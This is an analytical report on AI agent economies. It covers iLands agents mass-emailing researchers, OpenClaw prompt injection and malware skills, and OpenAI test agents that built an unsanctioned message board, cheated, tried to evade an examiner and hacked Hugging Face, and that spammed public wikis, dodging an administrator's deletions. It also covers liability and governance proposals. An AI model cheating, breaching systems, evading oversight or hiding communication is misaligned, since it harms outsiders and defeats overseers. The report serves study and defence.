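Some agents find customers. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* (2026) describes one that licensed two songs for $100 and another that got a paid commission after writing to the philosopher Henry Shevlin. The company chose these successes, so they don't show what a typical agent earns.

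### What the token counts leave out

The company's count of agents has varied. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, and Dagens PS reports over 89,000 in early October. By 23 October, iLands' home page showed 77,508. The count may have fallen because many agents ran out of tokens or because the company changed its definition of an active agent. The home page now counts agents in "normal or low power mode" as active, which could include many that hardly do anything.

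According to Dagens PS, IFLScience's *iLands* (2026) also reports that 173 agents had gone dormant by September because they ran out of money. That is about one in 470 of the 81,000 agents, which seems far too few if agents have to support themselves and most struggle to sell anything. One possible explanation is that most agents were new and still had part of their starting grant. Some may also have been saving tokens in low-power mode. People can help too, since the site has a "Recharge" page and Lider mentions users who asked friends to enter a code to keep their agents running. So 173 isn't a reliable count of the agents that failed to support themselves.

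### What the operator's design dictated

PawLogic claims that nobody scripted the agents' social behaviour. Its best example is Sanctuary, a group of agents that pooled tokens to rescue others close to dormancy and appointed a spokesperson. When the platform introduced a daily limit on transfers, the group began recording IOUs and settling them later. This resembles the lending in Zhang and Shang's energy experiment, but PawLogic's evidence is a few stories from a three-week trial, told in a press release. The company also has a commercial reason to choose the most striking ones.

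Even if every story is accurate, the pattern in Sanctuary reflects conditions the company created. It put a price on each action, let agents transfer tokens, made agents go dormant when their tokens ran out, and then imposed the limit that led to the IOUs.

The same reasoning applies to the emails. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, told Koebler that he had received about 40 in a week, most of them asking for money in some way. Tang apologised and said the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind them. That may be true, but PawLogic didn't need to tell agents to email professors. Yun described looking for work as "a survival mechanic". An agent that needs money and can search the web and send email has an obvious reason to write to people whose interests match what it offers.

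Email is also so cheap that an agent can profit from it even if almost everyone ignores it. If an email costs c to write and send, and a sale brings in w, sending emails is profitable whenever the chance of a sale per email is greater than c/w. For example, if an email costs one cent and a sale brings in $20, the agent breaks even with one sale per 2,000 emails. This calculation leaves out the other 1,999 recipients' time, since neither the agent nor PawLogic pays for it.

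Each email may look polite and relevant on its own, and an agent may not know that dozens of others have already written to the same person. Sebo's inbox filled up because many agents separately reached the same conclusion. PawLogic can prevent this more easily than any individual owner because it runs the service that sends the emails. It has added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed, and Tang said it was still reviewing duplicate checks and limits on how often agents write.

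Besides sending unwanted email, an agent may share data that people give it. An iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent identified itself as AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett refused because he couldn't know where it would end up. An agent under pressure to earn may also accept a harmful job from a stranger. PawLogic's co-founder Lijin Chen said the company has several layers of protection but can't guarantee that agents will never act maliciously, especially if users encourage them.

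### Which faults a patch can fix

Moltbook's database was open because it lacked access rules, an ordinary software fault that would have exposed it just as much if every member had been human. The well-known fix took less than three hours. The hidden line in the Polymarket skills was also an ordinary technique. Koi compares ClawHub with older collections of shared code and browser extensions, where attackers have long published malware in useful-looking packages. Code scanning, reviews and stricter rules for new accounts can reduce that risk, but none will catch everything.

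ClawHavoc uses ordinary malware and relies on someone following written instructions. A person who pasted the command would have lost their passwords just as an agent's owner would. But an agent may follow the instructions with nobody watching, and may already have access to its owner's email, files and accounts.

Prompt injection, by contrast, works only because agents treat text as instructions. In one example from *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), an owner asks an agent to summarise a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent reads a command hidden there in invisible characters. The paper also cites an audit that rated OpenClaw's resistance to prompt injection at only 57 per cent.

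No single patch can remove this weakness, because an agent has to read outside text to be useful. Repairing Moltbook's database, for example, did not stop its agents from obeying instructions planted in ordinary posts, which anyone with an account could still write. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls the exposure "structural" because these agents constantly take in material from many sources while able to browse, read files and use tools. Owners can still limit the damage by giving an agent fewer permissions and requiring approval for payments or new software.

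## Services that agents built for themselves

Sanctuary, the rescue group on iLands, depended on the tokens, transfers and messages that PawLogic gave its agents. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI had no such tools because the company meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they set up a message board themselves. About 1,200 agents used it over five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

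This is the best-documented agent-built service so far, because outside investigators could read the messages and much of the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety.

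### A request for help

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way, which the test's developers did not intend. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

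Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents running at the same time, and it repurposed infrastructure they all shared to leave them a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

No agent could supply a proper solution because the task was impossible, not because the agents lacked capability. After a few hours of exchanging questions, most of them started looking for ways to cheat.

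PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier. Another board had existed in June, but OpenAI wiped it on 6 July when it replaced the shared system after an outage and a security investigation. New boards appeared within about a day of the tests restarting. In a conference presentation, OpenAI said agents had also used unsanctioned boards during training since May.

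These repeated appearances suggest that agents built the service because they needed it, not because one agent had an unusual idea. But the evidence is weaker than if unrelated agents had each invented it. Nearly all the July agents were copies of one model in the same surroundings, so thousands of others might notice anything one copy noticed. The model may also have picked up the habit in training.

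### How the agents divided the work

More than half of the messages on the main board passed on information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests.

| Type of message, 7–13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

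Agents also exchanged over 5,000 files. The five types total 70,288 messages, but Wijk and colleagues give about 63,000 elsewhere, so their headline figure of more than 70,000 messages and files is safer to cite than any exact count.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of notes so that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent, whose name OpenAI partly redacted, wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work to particular agents.

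The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from the coordinator, either directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 17 and 48 per cent. The coordinator was influential, but shutting it down would probably not have stopped the board, because other agents sent about 90 per cent of the assignments.

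Agents also developed rules for shared resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and each resource could have an owner. In one team, only an agent called B was allowed to change a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what an agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

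The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Another found that something it had put on hold had changed anyway, and suspected that a reckless or malicious agent had changed it.

Some conventions took more than one attempt. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first, and the practice spread. One later inbox collected 124 entries.

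Until almost the end, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they signed 429 messages, well under 1 per cent of the total. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

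An agent-built service can have an attack surface of its own. Agents on the board took requests from strangers and often treated them much like instructions. An outsider with access to the board could have posted as the coordinator and given orders. Wijk and colleagues do not describe any outsider doing this.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Several of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. One agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter argued that the agent's chances were already ruined and that the result would "save hundreds", and the agent went ahead.

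Another agent announced a test that might crash its session, promised to report back, and never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat the test. The group lost one agent before the warnings went out, whereas isolated agents might each have made the same mistake.

The volunteers often sacrificed little. Many had almost used up their budgets or expected to fail anyway. One that still had a very large budget wrote that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero" before it agreed. Not every agent put the group first. The one that proposed a particular kind of experiment later abandoned its attempt because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

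### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it found a way into one of the company's servers, and a second agent confirmed it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. By the following morning, agents had reached several private database records and code repositories and were sharing them on the board.

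Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 said they wanted information about how their test would be scored, 25 said they were following an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group; some gave more than one motive. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully, but the figures suggest that agents joined mainly because they expected the attack to be useful, and that loyalty to the group was secondary.

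The agents were probably wrong about its usefulness. They expected an automated examiner to check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their joint effort into getting past it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not set up such a check. A service can therefore grow around a need that its users only imagine, and still do real harm to outsiders.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators found one that declined to take part. Hundreds of agents had joined the attack because of the board, but agents also used the board to restrain each other at least once. An agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

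None of the agents tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Six days on site

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The company chose which period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. It also limited them to 30 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they mark.

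Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge in a footnote that they made some editing decisions partly because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

The bigger problem was the volume of material. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. The investigators could not rule out that it misled them deliberately, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

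These weaknesses affect some findings much more than others. The investigators had a stored copy of the board, so its existence, size and the wording of its messages are well established. The claims about motives and how well agents cooperated depend much more on the model's summaries.

### A programmers' wiki

A similar service had already appeared on the open web. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a publicly editable German-language site for programmers. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity.

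DseWiki had received about ten edits in 20 years before the agents arrived on 11 May, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, so their activity could easily go unnoticed. Some of them seem to have been answering web research questions against a time limit, and they left answers on the wiki for others to use. These agents may have been able to do the work alone, but the wiki saved them from repeating it. The July board was started to meet a different need.

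The agents also shared ways to cheat and avoid detection, and some tried to tamper with the wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 different names on the messages. One agent can use several names, so this is not a count of agents. Only three posts used the word "swarm", though it appears in much of the press coverage.

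The researchers attributed the activity to OpenAI on several grounds. About half of the names suggested a link with the company, but anyone can choose a name such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server records pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many others. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly after the episode, which is stronger evidence.

OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. The next day it confirmed the report's main point, writing that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement. The company said it had not disclosed the episode separately because it resembled unintended behaviour it had already reported, and it promised a framework for reporting such cases. It did not confirm the number of edits. According to The Straits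 Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), it also did not immediately explain why it had waited until after the Reuters story.

The researchers think the wiki agents ran on a different model from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). If so, the behaviour is not limited to one model, though both models would still have come from one company and might have had similar training.

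Other investigators soon found more sites. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the work of six individuals and groups, who all put the number above ten. One counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. Many of these investigators matched identical text or usernames across sites, which is reasonable evidence of a connection.

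Most of the new finds were small. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes some as only a handful of posts, many of which have not been independently confirmed or linked to any company. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, according to Fortune (2026). Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on some text-sharing sites about a task on Iowa cancer statistics.

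### A zoo gate in Chengdu

In a case from China, many agents ran into difficulty, but no one has found a board that they used. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents running on the cloud service of the technology company Tencent repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. They were answering questions such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use.

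Swarmchasers, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the traffic and published a report. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* puts their count at 2,818 attempts, while other articles put it at more than 2,600. Most attempts failed or returned a login screen or a blank page. Tencent acknowledged that agents it was using to evaluate other companies' models had browsed in ways it did not intend, and said its own Hunyuan models were not involved.

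Tencent found no evidence of coordination. Infobae's *Se descontrola una nueva flota de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Swarmchasers likewise call the agents a fleet and not a swarm, because they acted individually. The case therefore suggests that a common obstacle and many agents running at once are not enough to produce an agent-built service. The agents may have had no convenient place to write to each other, or their models may have been less likely to look for one. Swarmchasers could not identify the models and saw only the traces that agents left on public services, so they may also have missed some contact.

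The agents did accept help when someone offered it. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* (2026) reports that the researchers added invisible text to a web page after noticing that some agents had found their published work. The text advertised a messaging service where agents could ask questions, and falsely claimed that the service had already helped others. Messages began to arrive on 7 October. One agent described its task but refused to reveal more about its system, citing security. It thanked the researchers after confirming that six labels on a map matched its own results.

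This was a third-party service that existed only to attract agents. Swarmchasers used it to ask questions, but a criminal could set up the same kind of service to collect confidential information or hand out harmful instructions. Agents that are stuck have a reason to read an offer of help, so such offers are a promising form of prompt injection.

### Who bears the cost

Agents may communicate through any place where they can write, such as a neglected wiki, a text-sharing site, or a company's internal systems. This can happen even if the owner has no dealings with AI, and the owner may have no idea whose agents they are.

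At the peak, agents created about 400 pages a day on DseWiki while the administrator deleted about 100, according to Gulf News. At those rates, the site would have gained about 1,500 unwanted pages over the five-day struggle. The agents noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and gave some new ones names beginning with "ZZZ". They also replaced the front page with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times.

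Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that the operator had spent hours cleaning up and that OpenAI had not been in touch. A few hours of cleanup may be a substantial burden for a volunteer, but creating that work took the agents negligible effort, as did filling strangers' inboxes for the iLands agents.

In the Tencent case, an agent obtained real data from Amap using a key and security code exposed in another company's public code. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026) reports that the researchers couldn't tell whose account was billed.

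Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone may post, or close an old site to new edits. These measures would have made DseWiki less convenient for agents, but they also make a site less open to people. They may only move the problem elsewhere, as OpenAI found when it wiped the June board and agents built others. The company that runs the agents is better placed to act because it can see their traffic and stop them. OpenAI had a warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded its shared system and caused it to fail.

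A board can also outlast the agents that built it. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board at OpenAI and adopted the first group's signing scheme. Ending such a service requires both stopping the agents and removing what they wrote.

### How much the boards signify

Cotra and her co-authors conclude that the July agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. The experiments in which agents lost their own runs support this well. An isolated agent can't use what it learns from a crash, but on the board hundreds of others could. If they are right, the July case is another reason not to rely on testing agents one at a time.

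In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects more capable agents to create their own means of communication increasingly often, and worries that this could make it easier for them to develop goals their makers don't share. The July evidence supports his prediction better than his worry. Agents did write about helping "peers" and "the collective", but most of what they did together was still meant to get a passing score on the test.

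The agents' behavior may also have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI gave many agents impossible tasks, ran tens of thousands of them at once, and connected them to a system that did not keep their activity separate. One of its researchers noted that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily. The investigators did not examine this. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) treats the wiki episode as another accident with agents whose web access was only "supposedly" controlled. Satter and Seetharaman describe the activity on the other sites as closer to spam than to hacking.

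Leitner objects to any blame being placed on the agents and says that responsibility lies with the people and organisations behind them. Leitner is right about who should answer for the damage, but that doesn't make the agents' behaviour easier to predict. OpenAI gave them a test, but the agents created the board, made the rules and decided to attack Hugging Face.

The descriptions of loyalty and sacrifice deserve more caution because they come from text that the models generated while working, most of which another model selected and summarised. Such text can record what an agent was about to do without reliably explaining why. The agents may also have been imitating accounts of human teamwork in their training data.

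It is also not unusual for agents to divide labour. When Anthropic deliberately ran a group of agents to look for security flaws, they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic also found that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another's work. The July agents had the same difficulty, with broken holds, duplicated effort and a 40-second veto.

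The ordinary explanations account for how the boards began, and Cotra's reading is about what agents could do with them, so both can be true. An accident that gives 1,200 agents a way to pool stolen credentials is still dangerous. The explanations differ more on how often to expect such boards. Better tests should make them rare if impossible tasks and poor isolation were the main causes. But if capable models tend to look for one another whenever help would be useful, boards should also appear around tasks that agents can do, as one seems to have done on DseWiki.

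An experiment could help to separate these possibilities by giving the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks on a shared system and counting the boards that appear. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could not try this with the main model from July because they had no way to run that model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

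## Who is responsible, and what rules have been proposed

An AI agent has no legal identity, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. When an agent hires a worker and the job harms someone else, a court has to look at the people and companies around the agent. A July 2026 commentary in JURIST, by a lawyer licensed in Iran, describes a case that shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility.

Someone wants to know where a person lives, works and sleeps without going near them. They tell an agent to find out everything it can about the victim's daily routine, and the agent posts three jobs. One worker checks what time somebody leaves a certain building each morning, another photographs an address the victim visits in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is parked outside a house at night. Each worker collects a fee, and only the agent and its owner see the combined results.

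### Owner, developer, marketplace and worker

The owner is the easiest to hold responsible, if the victim can identify them. According to JURIST, criminal liability generally depends on intent, knowledge or recklessness, and civil liability on whether the harm was foreseeable. This owner intended to track the victim, even though they delegated the errands.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the owner never asked for anything unlawful. A landlord might tell an agent to recover unpaid rent from a former tenant, and the agent might hire someone to watch the tenant. JURIST calls this a new problem because no earlier tool routinely generated instructions that its operator couldn't foresee, but that may overstate how unforeseeable the instructions are. An owner who gives an agent money and a hiring tool may not foresee a particular job, but can foresee that the agent will send strangers to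 do things. Employers are already liable for some acts of employees that they never ordered, although courts may not treat an agent's owner the same way.

The developer's responsibility depends on what went wrong. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) list seven possible causes of harm, including a faulty model, faults in the software around it, a malicious request from the user and an attack by another agent. They expect different parties to be liable for different causes, if anyone can establish the cause at all. With OpenClaw, "the developer" could mean the company that trained the model, the people who wrote OpenClaw, or the author of a skill.

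JURIST raises the concern that the marketplace will escape responsibility through a disclaimer in its terms of service. But the disclaimer is an agreement between the site and its users, and the victim never accepted it. The site has a better defence if each job looked ordinary. That defence is weaker if one account posted all three jobs, because the site could have compared them.

The workers in this case probably knew too little to be at fault. Someone who opens a bank account for a stranger is more likely to be at fault, because the request itself is suspicious.

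Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent need their own ways to learn what happened, contest it and get a remedy, because they neither gave the agent its task nor operate it. RentAHuman's payment dispute procedure does not help someone the workers were watching.

### Employee or contractor

A worker who doesn't get paid also needs to know whom to sue. RentAHuman says that agents "hire" and "manage" people. As JURIST points out, this leaves open whether the contract is with the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform. The account holder seems the most natural answer, since the agent usually spends the account holder's money, but the worker may not know who that is.

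Courts have disagreed about whether people who find work through an app are employees or independent contractors, even when ruling on the same company's app. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. France's highest court reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app. In January 2026, an appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion to the UK court about similar drivers. None of these cases involved a marketplace for AI agents.

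JURIST argues that the more exactly an agent specifies a task, the stronger the worker's claim to be an employee. This seems only half right, because by Coase's reasoning a fully specified errand is closer to an ordinary contract for a result than to employment. Someone who collects one package for $35 looks like a contractor. The claim to employment is stronger for a worker who records household chores every day and whose instructions change whenever software flags a problem with a video.

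The commentary also draws on legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*, in which he imagined a company that replaces its staff with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owners. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this, and that outsiders would hardly notice. JURIST takes his lesson to be that the law should look at who actually has control, whatever the paperwork says. On that view, a line in the terms of service calling workers contractors would matter less than who sets the price, changes the task and can shut a worker out.

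### Open and closed agent economies

Lawsuits come after the harm, and agents can act much faster than courts. Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider how to design the markets themselves. They classify agent economies by origin and permeability. People may build an agent economy intentionally, for instance to test agents safely, or it may emerge as agents spread. Permeability is how much events inside the agent economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect that, without intervention, a vast and permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

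The paper predates RentAHuman, Moltbook and the July message board, but its two features help to compare them.

| Case | Origin | Permeability |
|---|---|---|
| RentAHuman | Founders built the site; nobody planned who hires whom | High: real money pays for physical work |
| Moltbook | Schlicht built the forum; its practices emerged | High for information, because a post can influence an agent with access to its owner's files |
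| July message board | Emerged among agents | OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they attacked another company |

The July case shows that an economy's permeability depends on how well its barriers work, whatever the designers intended. The board was an economy only in a loose sense, because it had no money or prices.

Closing off an agent economy would keep fraud and sudden crashes from spreading to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents to automated share traders, whose rapid reactions to one another are the usual explanation for the "flash crash" of 2010. But they also write that a fully impermeable economy "would be useless". RentAHuman, for example, couldn't hire anyone if it had no contact with the human economy.

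Restricting agents would also take cooperation among their owners. OpenAI could stop its own test agents because it ran all of them, but OpenClaw's agents have thousands of owners. An owner who restricts an agent loses useful services, while everyone else's agents carry on as before.

Tomašev and colleagues propose partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents, with some human supervision when anyone exchanges it for ordinary money. This could slow the spread of a financial crash, but harm could still spread in other ways. iLands agents already use the platform's own tokens, and they still filled strangers' inboxes.

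Another proposal is oversight in three layers. Automated monitors would watch transactions in real time, a second automated system could freeze accounts while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. This oversight might detect one account posting three jobs about the same person, but it would miss messages on a platform that nobody had connected to it, such as the July board.

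Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when several agents cause harm together, the group be treated as one accountable entity, as the law treats a company. This would have added little in July, because OpenAI ran every agent. It might help when agents with different owners cause harm that none would have caused alone, but the group would need assets to compensate the victim.

They also suggest giving every user an equal budget of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. They acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would be left out unless other arrangements covered them.

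The paper argues for these proposals but tests none of them. It recommends starting with supervised pilots, for instance in running a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Equal budgets would be easy to abuse if one person could claim hundreds of them through fake accounts. It is also impossible to hold an owner responsible if nobody can find them. Solving both problems requires some way to connect agents with people.

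*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools that work outside the agent, much as traffic lights and number plates work outside the driver. The first is identity binding, in which a service verifies a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, as internet providers do with customer records in criminal investigations.

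An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent and can link it to any smaller agents it creates. In the surveillance case, an ID could show that the same agent had posted all three jobs, and identity binding could then lead the police to the owner.

Chan and colleagues also propose several other tools:

| Tool | Who might run it | What it could help with | What it would miss | Status in 2025 |
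|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Platforms or an intermediary | Unknown employers, fake accounts | Hijacked agents, lent identities | Used for people; argued for agents |
| Agent IDs | Agent providers, with sites checking them | Linking an agent's actions across sites | Agents with no ID or a stolen one | Argued |
| Certification | Independent auditors | Agents without basic safeguards | Faults that an auditor can't or won't check | Argued |
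| Separate channels for agents | Website operators | Cutting off agents during an attack | Agents that use the ordinary site | Early versions |
| Oversight layers | Owners and software makers | Payments or jobs the owner didn't want | Warnings that people ignore | Built into some agent software |
| Incident reports | Companies or regulators | Harm the developer can't see | Harm nobody reports | Open to people; argued for agents |
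| Rollbacks | Banks and platforms | Mistaken payments | Physical harm | Used by banks; prototype for agents |

Some of these tools have since come into wider use. Moltbook now links a small minority of its registered agents to people.

A rollback could protect an owner whose hijacked agent had hired someone. US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments. But a refund to the owner could leave an honest worker unpaid, and it would not erase a photograph the attacker had already received. Easy refunds may also make owners careless. Chan and colleagues reply that owners could pay an insurance premium or bear part of each loss.

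They hope that agents will report incidents involving other agents, especially when an agent's owner runs it locally and no company can monitor it. The July case is discouraging because none of the agents involved tried to alert a human. A reporting system would probably work only if developers also trained or instructed agents to use it.

Certificates can do harm if people trust them too readily. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't do the checks it claimed to do. In a 2009 study cited by Chan and colleagues, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

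### Privacy and borrowed identities

Identity checks reduce anonymity, which can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues accept this objection and say that some uses of agents may not need identity binding. Where binding is necessary, they suggest limiting what others can see, perhaps to the fact that a real person is responsible.

Tomašev and colleagues favour zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the information behind it. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its whole budget. They also want proofs that make it hard for observers to link an agent's activities over time. This protects ordinary users but would also make it harder to notice that one agent had posted all three surveillance jobs. A possible compromise is to let an intermediary link the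 jobs after a court order, though people would then have to trust the intermediary.

Checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. When the JURIST writer tried to register with RentAHuman from Iran, the site displayed a message that bounties were not available there, without citing a law. This is one person's experience, but the writer argues that automated compliance checks often block more than sanctions require.

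Real identities can also be misused, since thieves can steal an agent's ID and people can lend theirs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "proof of personhood", which confirms that an account belongs to a unique human, for example through an iris scan. But it can't confirm that this person is the one using the account. Some of RentAHuman's early jobs were for opening accounts, so an attacker could get the identities they need through a marketplace for hiring people.

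### Sixteen institutions for agents

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues that separate tools are not enough and asks which institutions a society of agents would need. Ruan uses a framework from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable society must secure resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into the same four, which gives sixteen institutions, including a constitution, a membership system, a court and a body that certifies skills.

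To find out how much of this already exists, Ruan asks whether each institution has the necessary infrastructure, is operating, coordinates with the others and rests on written principles. The OpenClaw ecosystem scored 12 out of 64 in March 2026, with nine points for infrastructure, three for operation and none for coordination or written principles. For example, ClawHub could hide a suspicious skill, but Ruan found no appeals body for publishers who disputed the decision.

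Ruan's coverage score is inexact. The summary puts it at 19 per cent "at most", but a more generous scoring in the same paper gives 30 per cent. The text also gives the institution for collective decisions no points, but the table gives it one for MoltDAO, an experimental voting project. The general pattern of plenty of technology and little enforcement holds despite these inconsistencies. But the score measures how closely OpenClaw matches Parsons's theory, so a higher score would not necessarily mean that anyone is safer.

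Ruan would build the institutions in four stages:

| Stage | What it would add | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A constitution that software can read; membership with penalties | The OpenClaw Foundation |
| 2 | Tests for new agents, monitoring of their behaviour, certificates for skills | AI safety institutes and regulators |
| 3 | Appeals, formal voting and forums | Online voting organisations and standards bodies |
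| 4 | Shared funds and common technical standards | Online voting organisations and standards bodies |

Ruan estimates that the first institutions could cost $1 million to $5 million a year. Under the membership system, owners would deposit money and lose some of it if their agents broke the rules. This might have deterred the people behind ClawHavoc, the campaign that filled ClawHub with malware. According to Ruan, they faced no financial penalty and no consequences tied to their identities. The system would do less to deter someone who could afford to lose the deposit, or to stop an agent that never joined.

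Ruan's plan introduces penalties in the first stage and appeals in the third. This order conflicts with Ruan's own warning that penalties without appeals could exclude people who have no way to contest the decision.

Ruan doesn't test the design. The closest evidence cited is an experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, in which instructions alone failed to prevent collusion but rules enforced at runtime reduced it. Enforced rules can also have unwelcome effects. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, elected agents with real control over work increased inequality.

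Ruan also has an interest in the outcome. The author works at the NetX Foundation, and a working paper from March, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), proposes an agent economy built on NetX's blockchain and coordinated by its token, $NETX. This is a reason to be careful with the recommendation in *Governance by Design* to use blockchain identities and deposits. The working paper also proposes making agents legally identifiable businesses. A victim could then sue the business, but a judgment would be worth little if the business had no money.

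### New services and powerful incumbents

Rules written for a known service can easily fail to cover the next one. A law on marketplaces where agents hire people would cover RentAHuman but not the July message board. Ruan therefore proposes specifying functions, such as enforcement and appeals, instead of naming sites. Chan and colleagues attach many of their tools to the agent, so the tools still apply when the agent moves to a new service.

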